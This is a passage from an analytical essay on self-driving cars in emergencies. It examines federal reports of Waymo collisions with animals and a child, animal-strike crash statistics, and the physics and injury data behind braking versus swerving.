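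However, the reports are poor evidence of what else a car could have done. Alam and colleagues could not recover the self-driving car's speed or its lane from many of them (76% each), and the other party's speed was missing from 88%. Without those details, nobody can work out whether the car had room to stop or whether the next lane was free. Manufacturers also write the reports, so the finding that they blamed the other road user in 83% of them reflects only the companies' accounts.

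Using nationwide federal records, NHTSA analysts classified 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a driving system had been in control during the previous 30 seconds (Wiacek, 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*). In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the self-driving vehicle was stationary. The analysts found only 21 cases in which a car or other light vehicle ran forwards into a pedestrian or an animal, and their coding does not separate pedestrians from animals.

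A stationary car may still have been reacting to something, however. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10837* (2025) describes a dog entering the road in front of a Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025. The driving system began to brake, and a test driver then took over and braked to a stop. The driver behind swerved left, clipped the back of the Waymo, continued into the next lane and hit the dog, which then left the scene. The company reported no human injuries. The form lists the Waymo as stopped, so a count of crash types would not show that the crash began with the car braking to avoid a dog.

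### Animals and a wrong-way driver

The federal reports include at least ten incidents between June 2024 and May 2026 in which a Waymo hit an animal while driving itself. Four happened in San Francisco before the end of the period Alam and colleagues studied, yet they found only one animal in the California reports. Companies may not have had to file a California report on an animal's death, or some of the strikes may be among the 46 cases in which the other party was unknown. Either way, the California figure is too low to use as a count of animal strikes.

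Seven of the ten known animal strikes happened after the end of 2024. Between then and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 220 million miles without a human driver, which makes one known strike per 31 million miles. The true rate is probably higher, because there may be other reports and companies have not had to report the most minor collisions since June 2025.

In six of the ten incidents, an animal suddenly entered the car's path. NHTSA's Phoenix report from June 2024 describes an animal, probably a cat, that ran out from the side of the road. In NHTSA's Tempe report, an animal emerged between queued vehicles. In a second Phoenix report and two Austin reports, animals came from beside parked vehicles. Both Austin streets were narrow, with cars parked on each side, so the Waymo would have had little room to steer.

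The sixth animal ran into a junction in Los Angeles in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026), the Waymo slowed but still hit it at a recorded 28 mph (45 km/h). None of these accounts describes a choice between the animal and a person, but they rarely mention who else was nearby. In a San Francisco report from October 2024, a small dog was lying in the road, apparently because the vehicle ahead had already hit it. That vehicle may have hidden the dog until the last moment, or the Waymo may have failed to detect it.

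The incident closest to a survey dilemma involved another car rather than an animal. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11417* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo in Phoenix that met a car coming the wrong way in its lane at 1:35 one morning in July 2025. While braking, the Waymo steered left and then back to the right, but the other car moved towards it each time. Their front corners collided while the Waymo was travelling at 12 mph (19 km/h). Nobody reported an injury.

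Davnall's rule of braking in a straight line does not cover a vehicle that keeps approaching, and here the driving system steered. The system also changed its plan as the other driver moved, which fits Roff's description of a sequence of decisions. But the report does not mention anyone whom the Waymo endangered by steering.

### A cat, a dog and a child

The Waymo that killed KitKat, a cat, in San Francisco in October 2025 did not face a forced choice. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the car had stopped at the kerb late in the evening to pick up passengers. As they got in, the cat sat down partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched at the front of the car, apparently reaching for the cat, which moved further underneath. The pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement, the car pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat.

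The car could have waited a few seconds. The report does not establish whether the driving system had detected the cat or whether Waymo worked out the sequence afterwards from recordings. The fault lay in the system's perception if it had lost track of the cat, or in its priorities if it had recorded a cat under the car and moved off anyway. For a planner that scores an animal's death as 0, as the Munich one does, sparing a cat does not justify even a few seconds' delay. In either case, the system should have treated a person reaching under the car as a warning.

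Another Waymo hit a dog in San Francisco a few weeks later. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) matches the incident by month and city, though it mentions only a "domestic animal". The front right side of the car hit and injured the animal in the car's lane at a recorded 20 mph (32 km/h). A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 6 metres once the brakes are on. The car should have been able to stop if the dog was in view from much further away, but if the dog ran out closer than that, the car may have had only a choice between braking and steering. The report does not give the distance or mention braking, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

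The third incident is much better documented. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

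Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quicker braking cut the energy of the impact to less than a fifth of what it would have been.

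The estimate comes from Waymo's own model and puts the human driver in "this same situation", so it does not address whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school at that time of day. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

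A simple calculation suggests that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. The limit where she was crossing was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

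Once the girl was in the road, all three proposals would probably have led to the same response, because stopped cars filled the lane to the left and she was running towards the right. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13850* (2026) mentions hard braking but no steering. The earlier choice of speed was harder, because driving more slowly past every school would protect children but delay passengers and other drivers. Chatham was right that the important decision often comes a few seconds before the emergency, but that decision still involves a trade-off between people.

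### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

A few incidents cannot show how safe the cars are overall. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, excluding motorways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

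Waymo published more recent figures in September 2026, covering more than 270 million miles up to the end of June. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than its benchmark for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. People outside the car therefore benefit too, whereas Program B in Awad and colleagues' statistical trolley argument mainly benefited passengers.

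These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about rare events. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a result compatible with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many.

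Dilemmas may be rarer still. If they happen once in a billion miles, there is only about a 24% chance that one occurred in Waymo's 270 million miles. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In Teoh and colleagues' data, none of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 mph (72 km/h), so the data are little help in predicting how a driving system would handle a deer at 90 km/h.

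Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a Waymo swerves and two vehicles behind it collide with each other. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that neither side of the comparison counts such secondary crashes.

Low crash rates don't show how well self-driving cars choose in an emergency. A fleet could have a low rate because it rarely faces forced choices or because it handles them well. Waymo's figures to the end of 2025 include two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 46 for human drivers over the same distance. Its cars evidently seldom hurt anyone by running off the road or hitting an object, but that could be because they swerve safely or because they hardly ever swerve.

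### Counting the events that end well

Unlike the outcomes in trolley-style surveys, those in the incidents above were all uncertain. The Waymo in Phoenix had a real choice of manoeuvres, but it could not predict how any of them would end. The girl and several of the animals appeared so late that braking was the obvious response. The closest survey match is Meder and colleagues' experiment with uncertain collisions, but in that experiment swerving always endangered a bystander, and no report above describes a bystander at risk from a swerve.

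But these are only the events that ended in a collision. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 50 years to record ten events of a kind that happens once in a billion miles, though a growing fleet would need less time. Near misses are probably far more common, so counting them would give an answer much sooner.

Companies could collect the necessary data by having their planners record every moment when all available paths exceeded a set level of risk. The Munich planner already has to identify those moments. Regulators would also need the number of miles driven on each type of road. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and location, a clear record of who or what was driving just before impact, and limits on how much of a crash description a company can black out.

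Someone would still have to decide how much risk an event must involve to count. A threshold of a 10% chance of serious injury would limit the log to grave emergencies, while a threshold of one in a million might include overtaking a cyclist. The count would also depend on whose harm the planner measures. Software that scores an animal's death as 0 would not log a deer in the road as a forced choice if the car could hit it without endangering a person.

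## What hitting an animal costs people

Hitting a deer rarely causes serious injury to the people in a car, but hitting a moose is far more dangerous. Software that chooses between braking and swerving must account for this difference, because the harm from hitting the animal determines how much risk is justified in swerving to avoid it. The data on this harm are fairly good, since drivers hit animals often and usually report it to an insurer, the police or a hospital.

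### How often drivers hit animals

The insurer State Farm estimates that US drivers filed 1.7 million claims for hitting animals between July 2024 and June 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan has nation's 4th-highest rate of drivers hitting animals, auto insurer says*. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Losses due to animal strikes* (2024) covers 3.87 million claims to 26 insurers from 2014 to 2023. Owners filed 6.8 claims for every 1,000 years of insured driving, so a typical car has about a 1 in 150 chance of an animal claim each year. The rate peaks in November, during the deer mating season, at more than three times the August rate. The claims do not record the species, but the institute believes most involve deer.

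The average claim rose from $3,176 in 2014 to $5,980 in 2023, probably because cars became more expensive. At the 2023 average, 1.7 million claims would cost about $10 billion a year in vehicle damage, not counting injuries.

Police records contain far fewer animal strikes. *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026), by the AAA Foundation, the American motoring association's research charity, estimates that 350,000 police-reported crashes in 2017 involved deer or other large animals, with 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths. *Nonfatal motor vehicle animal crash related injuries, United States, 2001-2002*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives 247,000 police-reported crashes in 2000 in which a car, van or other light vehicle hit an animal.

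Insurers count more strikes mainly because many minor ones are never reported to the police, and AAA's estimate also leaves out small animals. How dangerous a strike appears depends heavily on which count is used. Crashes that began with an animal strike killed 210 people in 2024, which is about one death for every 1,700 crashes based on police records, or one for every 8,100 based on insurance claims.

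Even the death totals differ. The figure of 210 comes from *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which counts a death only if hitting an animal was the first harmful event. For 2017, IIHS counts 212 deaths and AAA counts 300, although both used federal crash data. AAA counts deaths in crashes "involving" large animals, which could include a crash where the car hit a barrier before it hit a deer. CDC's estimate of about 200 deaths a year in the early 2000s includes drivers who ran off the road while trying to avoid an animal. IIHS counted 177 deaths in 2001 and 170 in 2002. The difference of about 25 deaths a year might come from drivers trying to avoid animals, but CDC's figure is so round that the true number could be much lower or higher.

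### How people die when a vehicle hits an animal

In 2024, the collision with the animal was the most harmful event for 133 of the 210 people who died (63%). A rollover was the most harmful event for 26 (12%), a fixed object such as a tree for 16 (8%), and another moving vehicle for 16 (8%). Fires and other events account for the remaining 19.

An older study gives a different impression. Williams and Wells (2005), in *Characteristics of vehicle-animal crashes in which vehicle occupants are killed*, examined police reports on 147 fatal crashes in nine states between 2000 and 2002. They concluded that most of the deaths came from later impacts rather than from contact with the animal. The Auto Channel's *Tiz the Season for Stupid Deer Tricks, $1.5 Billion Worth* (2004) reproduces their breakdown:

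| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle, moped or all-terrain vehicle hit the animal and its rider fell off | 56 | 38% |
| A car or truck hit the animal, left the road, and hit a fixed object or overturned | 53 | 36% |
| A vehicle hit the animal, which went through the windscreen of an oncoming vehicle | 14 | 10% |
| A vehicle hit the animal and then another vehicle | 12 | 8% |
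| The animal went through a window of the car that hit it | 8 | 5% |
| A second vehicle hit the same animal, left the road, and hit a fixed object or overturned | 3 | 2% |
| Other | 1 | 1% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how the motorcyclists' deaths were classified. Williams and Wells treated a rider's fall as a later event, but a federal analyst could reasonably code the collision with the deer as the most harmful event. If the deaths of all the riders who fell are attributed to hitting the animal, the share of deaths attributed to that cause in the older study rises to 53%, much closer to the 63% in 2024. The rest of the gap could reflect safer cars, different coding or chance.

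Deer were involved in 113 of the 147 crashes. The others involved 13 cattle, nine horses, nine dogs, a bear, a cat and an opossum. Even an animal too small to hurt people in a car can cause a motorcycle to crash.

Motorcycles were the first vehicle to hit the animal in 37% of the fatal crashes, although cars, SUVs and pickups outnumbered them about 40 to 1. Motorcycles may also explain why deaths and insurance claims peak at different times of year. In 2024, deaths were highest from July to September, when more motorcyclists are on the road. The claims data, which exclude motorcycles, peak in November.

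Passenger vehicles hit the animal first in 54% of the fatal crashes. If that share still applied in 2024, about 115 of the 210 deaths would have followed such a collision, or roughly one for every 15,000 insurance claims. This is a rough estimate from an old sample, but it is probably a better guide to the risk in a self-driving car than the total for all vehicles, because driving systems drive cars and trucks, not motorcycles.

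Seat belts would lower the risk further. Of the people who died in vehicles other than motorcycles, 60% were not wearing one. Designers could prevent a self-driving car from setting off until its passengers have fastened their seat belts, so they could reasonably program its planner with a lower risk from hitting a deer than these records suggest.

But staying in lane can also endanger people in other vehicles. In 14 of the crashes, the impact threw the animal through the windscreen of an oncoming vehicle. Writers such as Lawlor want to protect people who are not yet part of an emergency. For them, the danger to oncoming vehicles counts against hitting the deer as well as against steering towards oncoming traffic.

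### Deer and moose

Clark, Fulton and colleagues, in *Moose-Motor Vehicle Collision* (2019), studied 50,281 collisions with deer and 7,061 with moose in Maine from 2003 to 2017. Twenty-six of the moose collisions (0.37%) killed someone. For deer, the number was ten (about 0.02%), according to Medical Xpress' *Traffic accidents involving moose are 13 times more likely to result in human death* (2019).

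On these raw figures, a moose collision is about 18 times as likely to be fatal. Where the animals live could explain part of the difference, if drivers tend to meet moose on faster roads. After adjusting for several factors related to speed, Clark and colleagues found that the odds of death were 13.4 times as high for moose. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.3 to 28.7, so the difference is clearly large, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

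Newer records point the same way. The table uses figures from the State of Maine for 2020 to 2024, sorted by the worst injury in each crash:

| Worst injury | Deer crashes | Moose crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 (0.01%) | 3 (0.25%) |
| Serious injury | 40 (0.13%) | 13 (1.1%) |
| Minor injury | 388 (1.3%) | 105 (8.7%) |
| Possible injury | 521 (1.7%) | 72 (6.0%) |
| None | 29,371 (96.9%) | 1,016 (84.0%) |
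| Total | 30,322 | 1,209 |

Both fatal deer crashes involved motorcycles. Over five years and about 30,000 crashes, nobody in Maine died after a car or truck hit a deer. That record is compatible with a risk of death of up to about 1 in 10,000 per crash. MaineDOT's *State of Maine Wildlife & Motor Vehicle Collisions 2017-2021* records one earlier death, in a 2017 crash that apparently involved a van and a heavy truck.

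Injury rates depend heavily on the vehicle. The Missouri State Highway Patrol's *Analysis of Deer Involvement in Missouri Traffic Crashes 2002* (2003) found that 7.5% of cars that hit a deer in 2002 were in crashes that injured someone. For motorcycles, the figure was 31 of 35, including one crash that killed someone. Maine's more recent rate for all vehicles that hit deer is 3.1%. Cars may have become safer, or Maine's police may hear about more of the minor crashes. A planner that used one state's injury rate in another could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

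### Why a moose is so dangerous

A moose can stand about two metres tall at the shoulder, and those in Clark and colleagues' region weigh roughly 360 to 590 kg. The front of a car hits the moose's legs, which are too thin to slow the car much. The body then rolls over the bonnet into the windscreen and roof, at the height of the occupants' heads. Three trauma centres treated 124 patients after moose collisions, and 61% had injuries to the head, face or neck. Seat belts and airbags offer little protection against a collapsing roof, and the car may slow too gently at first to trigger the airbags.

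Height helps protect people in larger vehicles. In Maine records from 2000 to 2004, 38% of car drivers who hit a moose were hurt, compared with 10% of drivers of SUVs, vans, trucks and similar vehicles, according to CDC's *Injuries from Motor-Vehicle Collisions with Moose*. Differences in seat-belt use, which the records did not include, could account for some of the gap.

How these injuries happen reveals a weakness in harm formulas based on change in speed, such as the Munich planner's. A 1,500 kg car that hit a 450 kg moose at 90 km/h would slow by only about 21 km/h, even if it carried the whole animal along. With a 70 kg deer, in the same case, it would slow by about 4 km/h. A formula that used only these changes would rate the moose collision as fairly mild for the occupants, because it would leave out the danger of the animal coming through the windscreen. The planner would need a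 separate estimate for tall animals, and its sensors would have to recognise one in time.

Better car design can reduce the danger, but Maine's records are too sparse to show by how much. Medical Xpress reports no deaths in 158 moose crashes involving Swedish cars, whose makers design them with such collisions in mind. At the average rate for all cars, 158 crashes would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so zero deaths would be more likely than not even if Swedish cars were no safer. Sweden has about 4,500 moose collisions a year and 10 to 15 deaths, a rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. That is a little below Maine's rate, but differences in reporting could easily explain the gap.

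### The average cost of a strike

The Maine reports also list federal estimates of what a crash costs society: $10,098,000 for a fatal crash, $585,600 for one with a serious injury, $177,500 for a minor injury, $122,300 for a possible injury, and $10,600 for property damage only. Weighting these by the number of crashes of each severity from 2020 to 2024 gives an average of about $16,000 for a deer crash and $63,000 for a moose crash.

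These averages are a form of expected harm measured in dollars. Crashes in which nobody was hurt account for 64% of the total cost for deer, while the three fatal crashes account for 40% of the total for moose. One more death in a moose crash would have raised the moose average by more than $8,000, so that average is much less stable than the one for deer.

The deer figure may still be too high for a car. It includes motorcycle crashes, and its $10,600 for property damage is well above the average insurance claim. Both averages depend on the dollar value the government assigns to a death or an injury, and neither includes a value for the animal's life.

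### The swerves that nobody counts

All these figures describe drivers who hit the animal. To judge whether swerving would have been better, a planner needs the same figures for drivers who tried to avoid it. Animal-strike counts leave out drivers who missed the animal but still crashed, and crash records don't include those who avoided it without crashing.

Misclassifying even a small share of crashes would make the count of animal-related deaths noticeably too low. IIHS counts 7,979 deaths in 2024 in crashes where the most harmful event was hitting a fixed object. If 1% of those deaths happened after a driver swerved to avoid an animal, that would be about 80 deaths, more than a third of the total for animal strikes.

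A spokesperson for AAA says in FOX Weather's *Animal versus car collision deaths spike in fall* that a claim for hitting an animal does not affect the driver's premium. A driver who swerved into a fence therefore has a reason to say the deer touched the car. If many drivers do this, the strike figures already include some failed swerves.

Some records identify drivers who tried to avoid an animal. The Missouri State Highway Patrol used the federal file on fatal crashes to separate crashes that began with hitting a deer from those in which a driver avoided one. In 2002, three people in the state died in the first kind of crash and one died in the second. The patrol's *Analysis of Deer Involvement in Missouri Traffic Crashes 2004* (2005) gives four deaths in the first kind and one in the second for 2004. Avoidance crashes therefore accounted for two of the nine deaths, or 22%, but with so few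 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. Missouri's own database covered crashes of every severity but had no code for avoiding a deer, so the patrol could not extend the comparison to injuries.

Michigan's crash form has a tag for crashes that are "deer involved" or "deer associated", according to *Investigation of Crashes with Animals*. If officers use "deer associated" for cars that swerve to avoid a deer and hit something else, the tag could provide a count of these crashes.

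Hospital data give the best national estimate. The CDC found that about 26,600 people a year went to US emergency departments in 2001 and 2002 with non-fatal injuries from encounters with animals on the road. Half were hurt by hitting the animal and half while swerving to avoid one, according to the Associated Press' *Animals blamed for many highway injuries*. Each group had roughly 13,300 people a year, so counts of animal strikes may miss as many injuries as they include.

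Nobody knows how many drivers swerved, so we can't conclude that swerving and hitting are equally dangerous. Suppose drivers hit animals a million times a year. Swerving would carry the same risk of injury if they also swerved a million times, but a tenth of the risk if they swerved ten million times. Ann Dellinger of the CDC told the Associated Press that the agency could not say "whether it's better to brake or better to swerve".

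Later research has not closed the gap. University of Georgia scientists reviewed 118 studies of how drivers behave around animals, and their lead author, Carson Pakula, says in Savannah River Ecology Laboratory's *Looking Both Ways* that little is known about which evasive manoeuvres drivers make. Simulators and decoy animals can test whether people notice an animal, but natural encounters are slow and expensive to observe. Self-driving cars could help because they record how they respond to an animal even when nothing goes wrong.

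The AAA Foundation is working on a new national study that will count both collisions with large animals and crashes that follow attempts to avoid them, using federal data and detailed records from at least one state. The project plan, *Crashes Involving Animals* (2025), schedules the work for all of 2026, and the foundation has not yet announced results. The study should improve the count of failed swerves, but not of successful ones.

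### How good is the advice to brake and stay in lane?

State Farm advises drivers who see an animal to brake firmly and stay in their lane, because many serious crashes happen when people swerve around a deer and hit another vehicle or lose control. Consumer Reports says only that braking in a straight line is often better than swerving suddenly.

The statistics that people cite for this advice are weaker evidence than they seem. Consumer Reports points out that about 20% of road deaths happen when a vehicle leaves the road and hits a solid object, but most of those crashes probably have nothing to do with animals. IIHS lists speeding, falling asleep and inattention among the causes, and 42% of the drivers who died in such crashes in 2024 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. The rollovers and tree impacts among the 210 animal-strike deaths are not clear evidence against swerving either.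 Those crashes all began with a vehicle hitting an animal, and the totals do not show whether the driver had swerved first. If the driver had only braked, the rollover or tree impact resulted from hitting the animal.

A better argument for the advice not to swerve is that car collisions with deer very rarely kill people. If the risk of a death is below 1 in 10,000, swerving is safer only if its risk is even lower. That is unlikely when swerving towards oncoming traffic or trees, though it might be true on a wide, empty road.

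The case against swerving is less clear for injuries. About 3% of Maine's deer crashes hurt someone, so if swerving hurt someone in 2% of cases, it would cause fewer injuries. It could still cause more deaths, because leaving the road at speed can be much worse than hitting a deer. Not swerving is therefore a reasonable default for deer, but the advice rests mainly on the low risk to people when a car hits one, because the risk of swerving remains largely unmeasured.

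Some people make an exception for moose, and the Maine death rates are a reason to. Suppose that a swerve on a certain road would kill someone 1 time in 1,000. That is five times the risk of hitting a deer (1 in 5,000) but about a quarter of the risk of hitting a moose (1 in 271), so swerving there would be a mistake for a deer but sensible for a moose.

Swerving does not always avoid the moose. Surgeons in northern New England treat what Medical Xpress calls "swerve-and-miss" injuries, where the car clips the moose and then hits a tree or another barrier. The exception also requires the driver, or the driving system, to tell a moose from a deer while there is still time to steer. That is hardest at night, when most moose collisions happen. Medical Xpress cites a Canadian study that found most drivers cannot see a moose more than 137 metres away in the dark, even with high beams, and cannot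 react in time above about 80 to 90 km/h. State Farm also advises drivers to go slowly enough to stop for an animal that enters their headlights.

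## Braking, swerving and the crashes that follow

State Farm's advice to brake and stay in lane is about animals. Davnall would apply it to any obstacle that is not a vehicle, mainly because swerving uses grip that the car needs for braking. Swerving does reduce the grip available for braking, but by less than she suggests, and at higher speeds a car can steer around obstacles that it could not stop for in time.

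### Grip as a shared budget

A car can slow down or turn only by pushing against the road through its tyres. A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one because the patch of rubber touching the road is momentarily still. If braking and steering together need more grip than the tyre has, it starts to slide, its grip drops, and the car becomes much harder to control. Davnall compares the maximum grip to a budget that braking and steering share. The comparison is good, but she describes the two forces as "added together", which wrongly suggests that a car using half its grip to steer has only half left for braking.

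Braking pushes the car backwards and steering pushes it sideways. Forces at right angles combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the limit is

$$F_{\text{brake}}^2 + F_{\text{steer}}^2 \le F_{\text{max}}^2$$

A car that uses half its grip to steer has √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of its grip left for braking. The figure is slightly less exact for real tyres, because weight shifts onto the front wheels under braking and onto the outer wheels in a turn, but 87% is still much closer to the true value than 50%.

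Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, and its tyres can slow it by at most 7 metres per second squared. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h. If it uses half its grip to steer while braking as hard as it still can, and hits somebody else 10 metres ahead, it does so at about 30 km/h. That speed would be 40 km/h if using half the grip to steer left only half for braking.

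### Stopping distance and swerving distance

A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from a speed of *v* metres per second stops in

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} = \frac{v^2}{14}$$

Now suppose that the car steers instead, accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared, and has to move 2 metres over to clear the obstacle. The time this takes does not depend on its forward speed:

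$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2}{5}} \approx 0.89 \text{ seconds}, \qquad d_{\text{steer}} \approx 0.89v$$

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. The two are equal at about 12.5 metres per second, or 45 km/h.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 7 m |
| 45 km/h | 11 m | 11 m |
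| 60 km/h | 20 m | 15 m |
| 90 km/h | 45 m | 22 m |
| 110 km/h | 67 m | 27 m |

On these figures, a car travelling at 90 km/h cannot stop in time for a deer 30 metres ahead but could steer past it. In towns, where most pedestrians are, braking usually needs less room than steering, or not much more.

The calculations make swerving look better than it is, because they stop when the car clears the obstacle, while it is still moving sideways at about 16 km/h. If it steers back equally hard, it travels another 2 metres sideways before it straightens, for a total of 4 metres, which is wider than most lanes. A car with only 2 metres to spare has to start straightening halfway across. The whole manoeuvre then takes about 1.26*v* metres of road, so steering needs less distance than braking only above 64 km/h. At 90 km/h it needs about 32 metres, which leaves no margin for avoiding the deer.

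Reaction time matters even more. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 37.5 metres at 90 km/h, and hits the deer before braking or steering. A driving system that reacted in 0.3 seconds would have 22.5 metres left. That is just enough to move 2 metres sideways, while braking alone would cut the impact speed to about 63 km/h.

If rain halves the available grip, the stopping distance doubles, but the swerving distance rises by only about 40%. At 90 km/h the car would need 89 metres to stop and 32 to move over. The speed above which swerving takes less distance than stopping would fall to about 32 km/h. Swerving therefore has a larger distance advantage on wet roads, although the car also skids much more easily.

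Davnall argues that if an obstacle is so close that even perfect braking leaves an impact above 50 mph (80 km/h), any swerve sharp enough to miss it will be "absurdly risky". For a car travelling at 110 km/h, that means an obstacle less than about 31 metres away. Moving 2 metres sideways within 31 metres takes a little over half the car's grip. Doing so within 23 metres takes all of it, and within any shorter distance the swerve is impossible. She is right about the closest obstacles, but between 23 and about 31 metres the car can still swerve clear, and the risk depends mainly on what happens after it has missed the obstacle.

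The danger of leaving the road depends on what is beside the lane. In 2024, trees accounted for 43% of US deaths in collisions with fixed objects, utility poles for 11%, ditches for 5% and fences for 2%, according to IIHS. These shares reflect how common each object is as well as how dangerous it is to hit. Still, a planner that assigns the same severity to every departure from the road ignores information that its sensors or map may already contain.

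### How badly a swerve can end

A car that loses grip while turning may spin and hit something side-on, and a door has much less room to crumple than the bonnet. Davnall takes her figures for the risk of death from Richards's *Relationship between speed and risk of fatal injury*, which used British crash records. For belted drivers at 30 mph, the risk was 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side. At 40 mph, it was 17% and 85%.

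The speeds in these figures are values of delta-v, the change in a car's speed during the collision, though Davnall describes them as impact speeds. The two are nearly the same if the car hits a solid tree. If it hits a parked car of the same weight, its speed changes by only about half the impact speed, so a delta-v of 30 mph would require an impact at roughly 60 mph. The figures therefore fit a spin into a tree on a country road much better than a slide into parked cars in town.

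Newer research appears to show no gap between frontal and side impacts. In *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024) studied 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of modern, well-rated cars in German crashes. They estimated that the risk of severe injury reaches 10% at an impact speed of 70 to 75 km/h, whether the car hits another head-on, hits an object or is struck on either side.

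But in the side crashes that Lubbe and colleagues studied, the front of one car hit the side of another, and the impact speed is that of the striking car. This differs from a car sliding sideways into a tree, and they also left out every crash with a rollover. The side-impact curves are based on few severe injuries: 12 among people on the struck side and seven among people on the far side. When Lubbe and colleagues did not correct for missing non-injury crashes, the speed at which the risk reached 10% on the struck side moved from about 70 km/h to 140 km/h. Modern cars may well have narrowed the gap Richards found, but we can't tell from these data by how much for a car that has spun off the road.

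Two American analyses help more with the choice of direction. Both used event data recorders, which store a car's speed in the seconds before a crash. Doecke, Baldock and colleagues (2020), in *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, related injuries to the speed at impact. Doecke, Dutschke and colleagues (2021), in *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, used the speed before the driver reacted. The table shows the speed at which the risk of serious injury reaches 1%:

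| Type of crash | Impact speed | Travel speed |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 28 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Single vehicle | not estimated | 48 km/h |
| Side | 51 km/h | 58 km/h |
| Front | 64 km/h | 81 km/h |
| Rear | 67 km/h | 96 km/h |

The head-on figures look inconsistent, since a car normally slows between the driver's first reaction and the impact. This is partly because the 2020 analysis defined head-on speed as half the speed at which the two cars were closing, so a slow car hit by a fast one counts differently in the two columns. Even so, head-on crashes clearly become dangerous at the lowest speeds and rear impacts at the highest. This supports Davnall's separate warning against steering towards oncoming traffic, and suggests that being hit from behind after braking is usually less harmful than crashing head-on after swerving.

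Like other crash data, these curves cannot give the chance that a swerve ends in a crash.

Davnall repeats a common road-safety statistic that cars kill 80% of the pedestrians they hit at 40 mph and 20% at 30 mph. She calls this a simplification, but both figures are also far too high. According to Local Transport Today's *Speed link to casualties probed* (2010), the British research that her side-impact figures come from put a pedestrian's risk of death at 1% at 20 mph, 7% at 30 mph and 31% at 40 mph. Monfort and Mueller's *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (2024) fitted a new curve to 202 American crashes. For a pedestrian and vehicle of average type, its formula gives about 1%, 7% and 35% at the same speeds.

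The close agreement between the two countries' data is reassuring, but the average obscures a large effect of vehicle shape. Monfort and Mueller estimate that the risk of serious injury or death at 56 km/h is 52% from a vehicle as tall as the median car in their sample and 91% from one as tall as the median pickup. They excluded children under 16, for whom vehicle height may matter even more.

Their formula also shows how much the mistake about grip changes the estimated risk of death. In the example of the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, straight braking gives a risk of about 0.5%. Hitting a second pedestrian at 30 km/h after a half-grip swerve gives about 0.8%, while the 40 km/h that simple addition predicts would give 2.6%. The mistake therefore makes swerving into the second pedestrian look about five times as deadly as braking into the first, when it is less than twice as deadly.

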